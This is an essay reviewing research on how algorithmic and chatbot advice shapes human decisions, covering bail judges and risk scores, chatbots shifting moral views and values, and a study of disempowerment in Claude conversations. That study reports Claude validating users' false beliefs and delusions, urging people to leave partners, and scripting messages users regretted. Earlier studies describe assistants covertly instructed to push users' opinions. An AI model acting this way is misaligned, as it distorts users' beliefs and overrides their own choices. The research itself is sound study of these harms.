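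Those overrides could reflect a different view of which mistake is worse, and nobody can prove such a view right or wrong. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 14 of those 80 miss court or get arrested again. If only 12 of the 80 defendants with the lowest risk scores would have done so, the judge has chosen the wrong people to release, however strict or lenient she meant to be.

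To make this comparison, the researchers had to estimate how detained defendants would have behaved if judges had released them. The court assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so lenient and strict judges saw similar defendants. The researchers could therefore use the behaviour of defendants whom lenient judges released to help estimate how similar defendants detained by stricter judges would have behaved if released.

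About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. On average, misconduct among the people they released was 2.4 percentage points (15%) higher than it would have been under the algorithm at the same release rate. Nearly 70% of the judges made overrides that were no better than random.

The weaker judges gave too much weight to facts that predicted little, such as an out-of-state address, and too little to some that predicted more. They were also more easily influenced by events. After they heard the case of a defendant arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, their release rate for the next, unrelated defendants fell by up to about 12 percentage points.

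Angelova and colleagues treat this drop as an overreaction to an event from which the judges could learn very little about the next defendant. Albright suggests that the judges' incentives may have changed instead. After seeing a release go badly wrong, a judge may think the next defendant is no more dangerous than she would have thought otherwise, but expect a worse reaction if she releases him and he commits a crime.

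The remaining 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. They were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement, but otherwise resembled their colleagues in politics, experience and demographics. In a survey, they said they paid more attention to defendants' mental health, drug problems and finances, none of which the algorithm used. The weaker judges put more emphasis on demographic factors, including race.

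This complicates the argument that people follow recommendations too closely. McLaughlin and Spiess's judge makes good use of what she alone can see, so discouraging her from acting on it makes her decisions less accurate. If most real judges would do better by ignoring what they alone can see, a moderate fear of overriding the software might make their decisions more accurate. But it would also discourage overrides by the best tenth of judges, which prevent crimes and missed court dates, unless the court could identify those judges and treat them differently.

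The recommendations seem to have influenced judges despite the high rate of overrides. In the same city, release rates fell sharply at the score where the recommendation changed from release to detention. Judges can follow a recommendation more often than its information justifies and still make poor choices when they override it.

Similar results exist outside the courts. Angelova and colleagues cite Hoffman, Kahn and Li, who found that managers who often overrode a hiring test ended up with worse employees. They also cite Finkelstein and others, who found that doctors and their close relatives are less likely than other people to follow medication guidelines. Doctors may know when a guideline doesn't suit a patient, but they also don't have to answer to anyone when choosing their own medication.

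### Judges who already know what they want

Some judges decide first and mention the risk score afterwards. For *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, Esthappan (2024) interviewed 27 judges in four large US criminal courts between July 2022 and July 2023 and watched 50 hours of bail hearings in one of those courts. Judges cited the scores when they were useful and otherwise set them aside. Hearings often began with a statement that a "statistically validated" assessment guided the decisions, but when a score was inconvenient, judges would announce a ruling "despite" it and give their own view of the case.

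One judge, whom Esthappan calls Garcia, described setting aside a high score for a 62-year-old arrested with a tenth of a gram of crack, because the score reflected a long criminal record. Months later, Esthappan watched her detain a man with a low score because he had been carrying a high-capacity magazine, which the assessment didn't take into account. In both cases her reason had nothing to do with the software, and the score doesn't seem to have influenced her.

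Judge Hall, by contrast, said that he sometimes used the score as "a justification to do something that a victim doesn't want us to do". When a victim wanted a defendant locked up, he could explain that the assessment and the law guided his choice of bail. He already thought the defendant should go free, but he might not have dared to release him without the score to point to. If so, the score changed his decision without changing his beliefs.

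A recommendation may offset an existing distortion in a judge's decisions. Suppose the public considers a harmful release 3 times as bad as a needless detention, which implies detaining defendants whose risk is above 25%. A judge who fears bad press might act as if a harmful release were 7 times as bad, which lowers his threshold to 12.5%. He would then detain a defendant whose risk he puts at 20%. If a recommendation to release removes the additional blame he fears, his threshold returns to 25% and he releases the defendant, as the public would want. Some of the additional leniency in Kentucky may have come from judges like this.

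Fear of this kind was common in the interviews. One court called it the local newspaper "rule", which meant avoiding any decision that might be in the paper the next day. Esthappan found that judges risked criticism if they released someone despite a high score and he was arrested again, but faced no political consequences for being harsher than a score suggested. McLaughlin and Spiess expected this asymmetry. It also means that a low score allows a judge to release someone but puts little pressure on him to do so.

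Time pressure matters too. Hearings typically lasted about five minutes, and Judge Brown said he relied on the score most when he had just run into court and hadn't read the file. Judge Williams found very high and very low scores helpful but middle scores much less so, which suggests that hiding the middle scores, as McLaughlin and Spiess propose, would deprive her of little useful information.

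Interviews can't establish what a judge would have done without the score, and judges have reasons to present themselves as independent. Surveys suggest that some judges follow recommendations they don't fully accept. In one by DeMichele and colleagues (2019), cited by Esthappan, 63% of judges said they always or often agreed with the scores, but 79% said their decisions were always or often consistent with the recommendations. The two questions differ, so reluctant compliance may not explain the whole gap.

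A recommendation may also stop protecting a judge from blame. He can share that blame with the legislature only while people still expect him to follow the recommendation. Esthappan cites Stevenson's (2018) evaluation of Kentucky, which found that judges' use of the risk assessment rose sharply and then fell just as sharply, as official support for it waned.

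## Can a conversation with an AI change the values a person decides by?

Suppose Ruth thinks a manager was wrong to promote his nephew, and a chatbot points out that nobody else may have applied. If this changes her mind about the manager, it hasn't changed her values. She cares about fairness as much as before and would still object to a second manager who passed over better candidates for a relative. If the conversation had instead led her to put family loyalty above fairness, she would probably judge the second manager less harshly too.

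A change in value priorities should show up in other cases where the same values conflict. Researchers can look for it by giving people new cases or by asking about their values in general. According to Rahman and colleagues, earlier research mostly measured what people thought or wrote about a single issue.

### False feedback about a person's values

An early experiment came close to measuring priorities directly. Chan, Doyle and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, asked people which of two 40-year-old patients should get a donor kidney. One patient would live longer after the transplant and the other had more children to support, so each choice put one consideration above the other. The researchers gave participants random feedback about what they cared about and told them it came from an AI, though no AI was involved.

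In the first study, 91 people made ten choices, received the feedback and then faced the same ten choices in a different order. Their answers hardly changed. In the second study, with 322 people, the feedback came before any choices. Participants told that they put life expectancy first chose the patient expected to live longer 56% of the time, compared with 45% among people who received no feedback. This difference just missed the usual standard for statistical significance. Telling people that they cared more about the children had no clear effect.

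In the third study, the figure was 45% with feedback from the "AI" and 40% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. It was 60% when the same feedback supposedly came from expert psychologists.

This is weak evidence about AI, but it suggests that people who haven't yet settled how to choose may accept somebody else's description of their priorities. A chatbot might have a similar effect on Ruth if it told her that she clearly valued her independence before she had thought about how much she valued it.

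### Moral advice

For *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (2023), Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl asked ChatGPT in several ways, two weeks after its release in 2022, whether it was right to sacrifice one person to save five. Some answers argued for the sacrifice and others against it. They then showed each participant one of these answers with a version of the trolley problem. In one version, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless somebody switches it to a track where it will kill one. In a harsher version, the only way to stop it is to push a large stranger off a bridge.

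People accepted the sacrifice more often after advice in favour than after advice against, and in the bridge version the advice reversed the majority view. Afterwards, 80% said they would have made the same judgement without the advice. The researchers had assigned the advice at random, so without it the groups should have made about the same judgements. But the judgements people said they would have made still differed according to the advice they had read, so many must have mistaken the chatbot's view for their own.

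The analysis covered only the 767 of 1,851 participants who could correctly say who had advised them and what the advice was. Krügel and colleagues had planned this restriction, but people who remember advice probably paid more attention to it, so the effect on all participants may have been smaller.

The experiment also measured only verdicts. A participant who judged it right to push the stranger may have come to care more about the number of lives saved, or she may have had no firm view about such a strange case and accepted the one she was given.

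Other studies fit the second explanation better. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) attributes the influence to the dilemma and not to the chatbot's ability to argue, because people facing a hard moral choice will take almost any advice for relief. Ikeda's *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (2024) reports two studies with 1,925 people. Participants with a greater fear of being wrong were more open to influence, while their trust in AI made no difference. Judgements based on negative emotions were harder to shift.

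Landes and colleagues found in an experiment that bad justifications put people off an AI's moral advice. This doesn't necessarily contradict the finding that unexplained advice works, because people who get no reasons can supply their own, whereas a bad reason gives them something to reject.

Advice can also change what people do by giving them an excuse. *Corrupted by Algorithms?* (2023) reports that people followed AI advice that encouraged dishonesty but not AI advice that encouraged honesty. If the advice had changed how much people valued honesty, one would expect the advice to be honest to have worked too. The paper's explanation is that advice to cheat provides a justification and suggests that cheating is normal. On this account, people's behaviour changed because the advice made dishonesty easier to defend, much as a low risk score helped Judge Hall justify a release he already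 favoured.

### Writing with an opinionated assistant

People also use language models to help them write, and the suggestions can favour one side of an argument. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people in the US to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone. The others saw suggested continuations from GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, which had hidden instructions to argue that social media is either good or bad.

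The suggestions roughly doubled the odds that a sentence would support the assistant's side. In a survey after the task, 45% of people with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of people who wrote alone. Both assistants had small effects, with *d* (the gap between two groups divided by the normal spread among individuals) at 0.22 for the favourable assistant and 0.19 for the critical one.

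Participants did not simply accept the assistant's suggestions. They wrote 63% of their sentences without using any, and even those who spent four to six minutes on the post leaned towards the assistant's side. Only 10% of people whose views matched the assistant's, and 30% of those whose views didn't, thought its suggestions were unbalanced.

People's posts leaned towards the assistant's side from the first sentence. If the assistant had persuaded them with good arguments, their posts should have shifted gradually. Jakesch and colleagues suggest that people may partly infer their opinions from what they have just written, although the experiment could not establish this.

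A person's opinion of social media can change because they have thought of a new benefit, without any change in their values. A follow-up study, *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026), tested issues closer to values. These included the death penalty, standardized testing and voting by felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. In two experiments with 2,582 people, attitudes again moved towards the assistant's position. Most people were unaware of the influence and warnings did not reduce it, according to Rahman and colleagues' summary of the results. An interactive assistant also changed attitudes more than the same suggestions shown as fixed text.

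Even an opinion on the death penalty combines values with beliefs. A person may turn against it because she has come to value mercy more than retribution, or because she now doubts that it deters murder. Asking her only whether it should be legal doesn't show which of these changed her mind.

### Five-minute chats and a two-week follow-up

Surveys immediately after a task can't show whether an effect lasts, so in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) questioned people again two weeks later. They asked 53 people recruited at the University of Hong Kong to rate eight acts from 1 (not at all immoral) to 9 (extremely immoral). One of the acts was a teacher hitting a student's hand with a ruler for falling asleep in class.

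After each rating, participants talked to a chatbot for five minutes. For four of the acts, the chatbot had hidden instructions to argue for leniency if the rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5. For the other four, it chatted about neutral topics, such as whether the participant preferred cats or dogs. Participants then rated the act again, and 47 of them gave a third rating two weeks later.

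| What the chatbot did | First rating | After the chat | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argued for strictness (26 people) | 3.2 | 4.4 | 4.7 |
| Argued for leniency (47 people) | 7.5 | 7.0 | 6.8 |
| Discussed a neutral topic (47 people) | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.4 |

Teng and colleagues conclude that the effect lasted and even strengthened. But unusually high or low ratings tend to move towards the middle when people rate again, a pattern called regression to the mean. Someone who gives the teacher an 8 in an irritable moment will probably give a lower rating next time. Because the chatbot always argued for lowering high ratings and raising low ones, this drift would look like persuasion.

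The researchers checked for this by looking separately at high and low ratings of the acts participants had not discussed. Those ratings did not change significantly during the session, so the evidence for an immediate effect of the chats is fairly convincing. Over the next two weeks, however, the high ratings of undiscussed acts also fell, while those for acts the chatbot had defended stayed about the same. This closed part of the gap, so the evidence that the effect lasted is much weaker than the table suggests.

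Participants had also spent five minutes thinking about some acts and not others. The experiment had no group that discussed the acts with a neutral chatbot, so it can't separate the effect of the chatbot's arguments from the effect of further thought.

Teng and colleagues describe the result as a change in moral values, but they measured verdicts on the same acts. The chatbot was instructed to bring up mitigating factors, such as pressure on the person or harm that could be undone. A participant might have judged the teacher more leniently after imagining her as exhausted and responsible for forty pupils, while still caring just as much about protecting children. Ratings of how much punishment people deserved changed less consistently, which also suggests that the chats did not change participants' moral outlook in general.

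### A thinking partner with no recommendation

Rahman and colleagues studied people's priorities directly, using chatbots that had no side to argue. They registered their study plan in advance and recruited 200 US adults. Each participant read three real requests for advice from Reddit, one at a time, and wrote a reply to each. The first person had to choose between a better-paid job in another city and staying in a city that he and his partner liked. The second was an 18-year-old who wanted to be a personal trainer, although his stepfather wanted him to study law. The third was about to move out of a home where he paid half the rent and cared for a younger sibling with a learning disability.

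Nobody used AI for the first or third reply. Before the second, 150 people talked to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini (50 per model) until they had sent five messages or ten minutes had passed. In their instructions to the model, the researchers described it as a "thinking partner", named no values, and told it not to advocate any, recommend an action or settle the question. The other 50 people, the control group, read a fixed text of about 350 words that combined responses from the same three models.

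After each reply, participants filled in part of a questionnaire based on the work of the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. It describes people with various goals and asks how similar the participant is to each, from 1 to 6. The researchers sorted the answers into four groups of values:

- openness to change, such as freedom and new experiences
- self-enhancement, such as success and power
- conservation, such as security and tradition
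- self-transcendence, such as care for other people

Openness and self-enhancement make up "personal focus", and the other two make up "social focus". The main score is the difference between them, with each value group weighted by its number of questions:

score = (4 × openness + 3 × self-enhancement) / 7 − (5 × conservation + 5 × self-transcendence) / 10

Suppose someone averages 4.5 on openness, 3.1 on self-enhancement, 4.0 on conservation and 4.6 on self-transcendence. Her personal focus is 3.9 and her social focus is 4.3, so her score is −0.4. If her self-enhancement rises to 3.8 and nothing else changes, her score rises to −0.1. Adding a point to every answer would not change her score, so the score measures which values she puts first rather than how readily she agrees with the descriptions.

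All four groups began with a social focus, with average scores between −0.29 and −0.47. After the conversations, the three chatbot groups averaged a personal focus. Relative to the change in the control group, scores rose by 0.43 points for ChatGPT (*d* = 0.51), 0.38 for Claude (*d* = 0.46) and 0.31 for Gemini (*d* = 0.37). If scores follow a bell curve, shifts of this size would move a person from the middle of a group of 100 past about 14 to 19 others.

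Most of the rise came from self-enhancement. People's ratings of self-transcendence hardly changed, so they reported caring more about success but not much less about other people.

After the third reply, the chatbot groups' scores differed by −0.06 to 0.08 from those of the control group, which hadn't had a conversation, and none of the differences was statistically significant. The chatbot groups' scores had fallen, but not all the way back to where they started. Roughly a third of the gap closed because the control group's score had risen.

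Earlier attempts to change people's priorities were usually more direct. Rahman and colleagues cite a review of 25 experiments that found small to medium effects, often after researchers asked people to argue for a named value or prompted them to think about it. The effects of one 30-minute exercise were still detectable four weeks later. The chatbots produced an immediate shift of similar size without being told to promote anything, but that shift faded much faster.

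### How emphasis can change a decision

A chatbot that recommends nothing still chooses which considerations to mention and how much to say about each. If Ruth asks what she should think about, it might list her salary, prospects and independence before her partner. Everything it says could be true and relevant, but three of the four considerations would favour the job.

Psychologists have found that for a while after someone thinks about an idea, it comes to mind more easily and affects how they interpret what comes next. Rahman and colleagues argue that values work similarly. A person may care about both success and closeness for decades, but a value affects a particular choice only if something brings it to mind.

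Suppose Ruth thinks the move would add 8 points to her career and independence and take away 6 points of closeness. If she gives career and independence 40% of the weight and closeness 60%, the move scores 0.4 × 8 − 0.6 × 6 = −0.4, and she stays. If the conversation shifts those weights to 45% and 55%, the score becomes 0.45 × 8 − 0.55 × 6 = 0.3, and she goes. If the move took away 10 points of closeness instead, the score would be negative with either set of weights. A small shift in priorities changes the outcome only when the decision is close, but people are probably more likely to seek advice about close decisions.

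The experiment doesn't show that emphasis caused the shift, because the researchers did not measure how much of each conversation concerned personal goals. They think the shift most likely came from the Western leaning that audits have found in language models. That would explain why three companies' models moved people in the same direction.

But the conversations differed from the fixed text in other ways. People who chatted spent about 3.7 minutes longer on that part of the study, and they had to put their thoughts into words. A conversation could also introduce new considerations, while the fixed text only restated those in the original post. In all three posts, somebody wanted something for himself and had to consider what it would mean for his family or partner. Thinking longer about what he wanted might have increased personal focus even if the models had no leaning. To test this,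 researchers could ask people to spend the same time writing about the dilemma alone, or talking to another person.

### Did the advice change too?

The shift appeared in a questionnaire, where people rated what they value without having to give anything up for it. Somebody who has just discussed a promotion may rate success more highly without being any more willing to leave her partner for it.

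The participants' written advice could have helped settle this, but Rahman and colleagues didn't score its recommendations, so nobody knows whether people who had talked to a chatbot were more likely to tell the first man to take the job.

Participants' replies shared more wording with their own conversation than with another participant's conversation with the same model about the same dilemma. On average, an extra 5 to 7% of the distinct content words in a reply appeared in the participant's own conversation. Participants had evidently used something from the conversation, but those who used more of it did not show a larger shift in values.

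The replies did not become more alike. The dilemma accounted for 81% of the variation on a simplified map of their meaning, while people's group accounted for less than 1%. This doesn't rule out an effect on the advice, because the replies could differ from one another as much as before even if everybody became slightly more favourable to the move.

The groups were also too small to show whether one chatbot shifts priorities more than another. All three chatbot groups were compared with the same control group of only 50 people, so an unusual control group would have distorted all three results. The effect's appearance in all three comparisons is therefore weaker evidence than it seems.

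Finally, participants were advising strangers. Ruth has years of experience with her partner and will have to live with the outcome, so her priorities might be harder to shift. But she might also talk to the chatbot for an hour and tell it far more than these participants did. The experiment can't show which effect would be stronger.

### When a short-lived shift matters

A shift in values that fades by the next task can still affect a decision, because people often consult a chatbot just when they are making one. Rahman and colleagues cite research in which the values active at the time of a choice best predicted what people chose. If Ruth accepts the job by email straight after the conversation, she will have committed herself to the move before her priorities return to normal half an hour later. A brief change in emphasis could then affect where she lives for years.

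A shift in someone's values after one conversation may wear off by the next day. But a person who spends three weeks considering a move may return to the chatbot every evening. Each conversation might renew the effect, or the person might get used to it and respond less. Rahman and colleagues tested only one conversation and call for studies of repeated use.

Ruth's priorities before the conversation weren't necessarily better, either. She may have neglected her career for years because her partner's plans always came first, in which case a reminder of her own ambitions would help her weigh the decision more fairly. A questionnaire can show that her priorities changed, but not whether they are now closer to what she would endorse after longer thought.

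Rahman and colleagues warn that a profile of someone's values taken immediately after a conversation with a language model may partly reflect that conversation. This creates a practical problem for the value-flexible medical software that McDougall proposed. If the software asked about a patient's values in a chat, it could recommend a treatment that matches the priorities she reported then but not the ones she has when the side effects begin.

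## When does a system's suggestion displace the user's own intention?

A chatbot can displace Ruth's intention only if she already has one, and people often ask for advice because they haven't decided what to do. If she had decided to stay and the conversation persuaded her to go, an observer could compare her plans before and after. But she was undecided when it began, so there is no earlier plan to compare with whatever she intends at the end.

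Ruth may still have had something to lose, such as a leaning towards staying. She would also have reached some decision without the chatbot, but nobody, including Ruth, knows what it would have been.

### Half-formed intentions

*How Systems Treat Intent* (Ram, Kumaran and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 198 papers about AI systems for open-ended work such as writing, coding and design, and found that a request can leave things open for different reasons. Suppose Ruth asks a chatbot to draft a reply to a job offer and doesn't say how eager she wants to sound. She may not care, in which case any sensible draft will do. She may want to sound reserved so that she can negotiate, but have forgotten to say so. Or she may not know yet, and will find out only when she reads a draft and dislikes how keen it sounds. Ram and colleagues call this last kind of intent "indeterminate".

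A default tone is harmless if Ruth doesn't care about the tone. If she has one in mind, she will notice that the default is wrong and correct it. But if she hasn't decided yet, she may adopt the tone of a draft offered too early instead of choosing her own.

Offering Ruth several drafts leaves more of the choice to her, but the list still influences what she chooses. Ram and colleagues call this "candidate steering", because a user who discovers what she wants by picking from a list might have wanted something else if the list had been different. *The Boundaries of Automation* (Fourati, Schütze et al., 2026) mentions a well-known example, the compromise effect, in which adding an option makes an intermediate one more attractive. If Ruth is choosing between staying where she is and taking the job but coming home every weekend, the second option may seem drastic. If the chatbot adds a third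 option, moving away and ending the relationship, coming home every weekend looks moderate.

Fourati and colleagues argue that in some tasks, people form a definite aim only through the interaction. In one example, someone at first cares equally about quality and cost, sees that the available options all cost about the same, and then gives more weight to quality. Ruth might likewise care equally about her salary and her relationship at first, learn that higher rents would absorb most of the raise, and decide mainly on the relationship. The conversation would have shaped her intention, but few people would call that displacement, since she learned a relevant fact and drew her own conclusion.

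Having no finished intention at the start therefore doesn't settle whether the eventual one is hers. That depends on how she arrived at it.

### When a system treats a wish as a decision

Ram and colleagues also found that almost none of the systems distinguished tentative preferences from firm commitments. The systems acted on whatever the user communicated as if all of it were equally settled.

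Suppose Ruth has a job offer and types, "I think I'm going to take it." A friend might ask whether she is sure, but a system that treats her message as an instruction might draft an acceptance letter. She may then start wondering which start date to propose. On Bratman's account, people normally ask that kind of question after they have formed an intention. Ruth could send the letter without having decided to take the job.

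Ram and colleagues found that systems usually produce something for the user to react to, even when she already knows what she wants. This can also be a mistake, because a list of career options could lead Ruth to reconsider her decision to stay.

The review has limited bearing on life advice. It excluded systems that mainly give recommendations, and many of the systems it covered were research prototypes. Ram and colleagues also judged each system from its description in a paper, so they could tell what designers had built in but not what happened to users' intentions. Still, general chatbots write drafts and plans for people making personal decisions, so the same confusion between a wish and a commitment could arise there.

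### Tests for displacement

One way to tell whether an intention is Ruth's own is to ask whether she endorses it on reflection. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) proposes a version of this test for AI systems that shape people's preferences. It judges the whole course of events by the person's final preferences, and the influence passes if she wouldn't then prefer a readily available alternative. The test allows helpful influence, such as a chatbot talking Ruth into a move that she resists at first but is later glad about.

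But the influence may also have changed the preferences Ruth uses to judge it. Kanwal and Tran cite research in which people came to value an option more after they had chosen it, especially if their preferences had been weak or uncertain. A year after taking the job, Ruth may be glad she went, but she might have been just as glad if she had stayed. So although regret would be a sign that something went wrong, her contentment is weak evidence that the decision was her own.

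A test of awareness is whether Ruth would keep her intention if she knew how she came by it. If she learned that a recruitment firm had set up the chatbot to fill vacancies, she might want to reconsider, even if she had been happy with her decision until then. This test can therefore identify cases that a test of endorsement alone would miss.

People are often poor judges of where their views came from. Many participants in the trolley experiments by Krügel and colleagues mistook ChatGPT's view for their own. Ram and colleagues cite work on "induced" intents, in which people who repeatedly accept a system's suggestions come to believe that the ideas were their own. They also found that few systems record who contributed what, so users usually can't check.

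Knowing that a system may influence them doesn't guarantee that people will think independently, since warnings failed to protect people from biased writing assistants. An idea can also be someone's own even if they have forgotten where it came from. Ruth may not remember that her sister first suggested she might enjoy living alone, but if she has thought about it carefully, the idea can still be hers.

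Another test is whether Ruth can reverse the decision. Kanwal and Tran argue that when a system is uncertain about what someone wants, it should favour actions that keep that person's options open. By that standard, if Ruth is undecided, the system should suggest that she ask the firm for two more weeks rather than resign tonight.

Whether a decision can be reversed affects how much harm displacement can do, but it doesn't show whether displacement has occurred. Ruth may think for months and then make an irreversible choice that is entirely her own. She may also drift into a plan she never chose but could easily cancel, such as a weekly dinner with colleagues she doesn't like. People also tend to stop reconsidering an intention once they have formed it, so being able to reverse a decision helps less than it seems to.

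The tests work best together. If Ruth endorses the move, knows that the chatbot suggested it, and had time to change her mind, there is little reason to say that the chatbot displaced her intention. There is good reason to say so if she sent a letter she hadn't properly read, would have objected to the chatbot's sponsor, and can't get her old job back. Many cases will fall in between, particularly when the user is content with a decision but has forgotten where the idea came from.

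### Which influences are legitimate?

All three tests may seem to assume that the user once had an intention nobody had influenced. Kanwal and Tran point out that parents, schools and governments shape what people want, often on purpose. Aristotle thought moral education should train people's desires, schools try to teach tolerance, and public health campaigns try to make people want to stop smoking. If such influence is unavoidable and sometimes good, the useful question is which kinds are acceptable.

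One of their answers is to limit how far a system may move someone compared with what would have happened otherwise. They choose a baseline, such as no intervention or advice from a human tutor, and define Δ(t) as the distance at time t between the preferences they would expect with the system and those they would expect under the baseline. The influence is acceptable only if

Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(T) ≤ B, and Δ(t) ≤ δ at every time t

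where B limits the total and δ limits the gap at any one time.

Suppose Ruth's preferences consist of a single number, the weight she gives to her career, which starts at 40%. If she talked with a friend once a week for three weeks, the weight would rise to 41%, then 42%, then 43%. With the chatbot, it rises to 44%, 48% and 52%. The weekly gaps between the two are 3, 6 and 9 points, which add up to 18. If the limit on the total, B, is 20 and the limit for each week, δ, is 5, the chatbot stays within the total limit but exceeds the weekly limit in the second and third weeks.

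If the baseline were a careers adviser who would have moved her to 44%, 47% and 50%, the gaps would be 0, 1 and 2 points, and the same conversations would easily pass. The result therefore depends heavily on the baseline. Kanwal and Tran leave open the baseline, the limits and the measure of distance, but they warn that a baseline of no intervention can protect preferences that came from addiction or discrimination.

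Nobody can observe Ruth's preferences both with and without the chatbot. Researchers can estimate the chatbot's average effect by comparing randomly assigned groups, as Rahman and colleagues did when they measured people's values after a conversation. But an average can't show whether the chatbot shifted a particular user's preferences too far.

A stricter rule would allow only influence that is at least as good as doing nothing by every standard the person might come to hold. Kanwal and Tran discuss Carroll and colleagues' version of this rule and object that little passes it except doing nothing, which always does. A chatbot that followed the rule would often have to refuse to help Ruth, even though she had asked for advice.

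The size of the influence can't be the only criterion, because a large change may come from learning something true. Kanwal and Tran add that a system shouldn't make the factual beliefs behind someone's preferences less accurate. This is easier to check than whether the person's values have changed too much. If Ruth accepts the job because the chatbot wrongly told her that the contract allowed remote work, the influence was illegitimate even if her priorities barely changed.

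The comparison with schools also ignores people's ability to contest what schools do. Parents can read a syllabus and complain about it, and voters can replace the officials who approved it. A chatbot influences people in private conversations that differ from one user to the next, so a bias that would cause an argument at a school meeting may go unnoticed.

### Disempowerment in conversations with Claude

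In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for such influence in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from a week in December 2025. They consider a person disempowered to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgements aren't true to her values, or her actions don't fit those values. A transcript rarely shows what someone truly values, so they mainly measured the potential for disempowerment.

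Having the power to disempower someone is different from disempowering them. A doctor, for example, controls a patient's access to drugs and much of what the patient understands about his illness, but doesn't disempower the patient if the doctor acts as the patient would want.

Claude models rated the conversations for three kinds of potential distortion, on a scale from "none" to "severe". The rates in the table are from Anthropic's summary of the research.

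| Potential distortion | Example of a severe case | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | Claude confirms a delusion about a government plot | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgement | The user relies on Claude for moral judgements as a matter of course | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action | The user hands over many decisions in several areas of life | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

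Potential action distortion was the most common kind at the mild and moderate levels but the rarest at the severe level. This is partly because a severe rating required someone to hand over many decisions. A user who let Claude make a single decision, such as whether to leave her husband, would probably have been rated moderate at most, however important the decision was. The severe rates alone are therefore a poor measure of how often people let a chatbot make an important choice.

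About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, compared with less than 1% of conversations about software development. Software accounted for about 40% of all use, so the overall rates understate the risk for people who seek personal advice.

Potential reality distortion most often came from Claude agreeing with what users already believed, frequently about what someone else was thinking or feeling. Claude rarely made things up outright. In the value judgement cases, people asked whether they were in the wrong, and Claude called their partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told them to leave, without asking what they wanted from the relationship.

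The action cases come closest to displacement. Some users asked for help with romantic messages over 50 to 100 or more exchanges. Claude supplied the exact wording and emojis, and told them to wait three or four hours before replying. The users appeared to send the messages with few or no changes, then came back to ask what to write next.

### Asking for a script

These users asked Claude what to do or say, usually accepted the answer, and gave up their judgement voluntarily. Anthropic stresses that they weren't passive victims of manipulation.

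Asking for a script doesn't necessarily displace the user's intention. If a man wants to win back his ex-girlfriend and asks Claude for the right words, Claude is only helping him pursue an aim he already had. People have long asked friends for similar help with love letters.

A system's suggestion for how to do something can introduce an aim the user didn't have, as when a draft turns a request into an ultimatum. A user who agreed to let Claude write a message may not have weighed everything the message would commit them to.

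Sharma and colleagues give a similar example, in which someone who wants to protect a forest from development is short of time and asks an AI to write a public comment for her. The comment doesn't reflect her position. Her values and her beliefs about the forest haven't changed, but her action doesn't fit them.

### Regret and approval

The researchers also looked for signs that distortion had occurred. In 0.048% of conversations (about 1 in 2,100), people had apparently adopted false beliefs and acted on them. In 0.018% (about 1 in 5,600), people appeared to have taken actions that didn't fit their values. Many in this second group had sent messages that Claude had drafted or coached them to write, and then regretted it. According to the summaries, they made remarks such as "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition".

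Regret is an imperfect sign of displacement. A man who sends an AI-suggested message to win back his girlfriend and gets blocked may regret it because it failed, even if it said exactly what he wanted to say. If it had worked, he would probably have had no complaint. "It wasn't me" is better evidence of displacement than "I regretted it instantly", because it concerns whose message it was and not just how things turned out.

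Sharma and colleagues think the true rates are probably higher, since people may regret something weeks later and never return to tell Claude. They found no actual distortion of value judgements in this sample, but they don't conclude that there was none. Someone whose values have shifted may not notice, or may notice only years later.

The researchers then examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions had above-average approval. Approval was below average when people appeared to have acted against their values or made value judgements that weren't their own. This drop results partly from the definitions, because the researchers counted expressions of regret among the signs that this had happened.

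People who had apparently adopted false beliefs and acted on them still gave above-average ratings. This illustrates why endorsement is a weak test. Someone who thinks a chatbot has uncovered a conspiracy against him may be very grateful for its help.

High ratings could also affect future models, because developers use people's preferences in training. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, which scores possible replies during training, on 360 artificial prompts designed to elicit disempowering answers. Selecting its highest-scoring replies barely changed the share that were disempowering. Such training might not make the problem worse, but it wouldn't reliably fix it.

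### How far to trust the rates

The headline rates measure the potential for harm rather than actual harm. A conversation with severe potential may do no damage, for example if the user tells a sensible friend about the idea and then drops it. The researchers also looked at each conversation separately, so they couldn't follow someone who asked Claude about the same decision every night for a month.

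The rates depend on how accurately the models classified the conversations. Claude Haiku 4.5 first removed conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated the rest. In a test, more than 95% of Opus's ratings were within one level of a human's. This is a loose standard on a four-level scale, because a classifier that labelled everything "mild" would also meet it for all but the severe conversations.

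Accuracy matters most when the thing being measured is rare. If the classifier wrongly rated reality distortion as severe in just 1 in 2,000 conversations, those mistakes would make up about two-thirds of the severe cases it found. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating the figures as precise. A model also wrote the summaries of what users did, and the remarks in them are illustrations, not exact quotations.

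Anthropic was also studying its own product. Two of the four authors worked there, and Claude models classified Claude's conversations. The company has an interest in reporting low rates of disempowerment potential, although it did publish unfavourable results, including an increase over time in the share of user-rated conversations with such potential. The researchers couldn't tell whether the increase came from the models, the users or changes in who leaves ratings. They published the classifier's instructions so that others can repeat the analysis on other chatbots, but outsiders can't check the original classifications because the transcripts are private.

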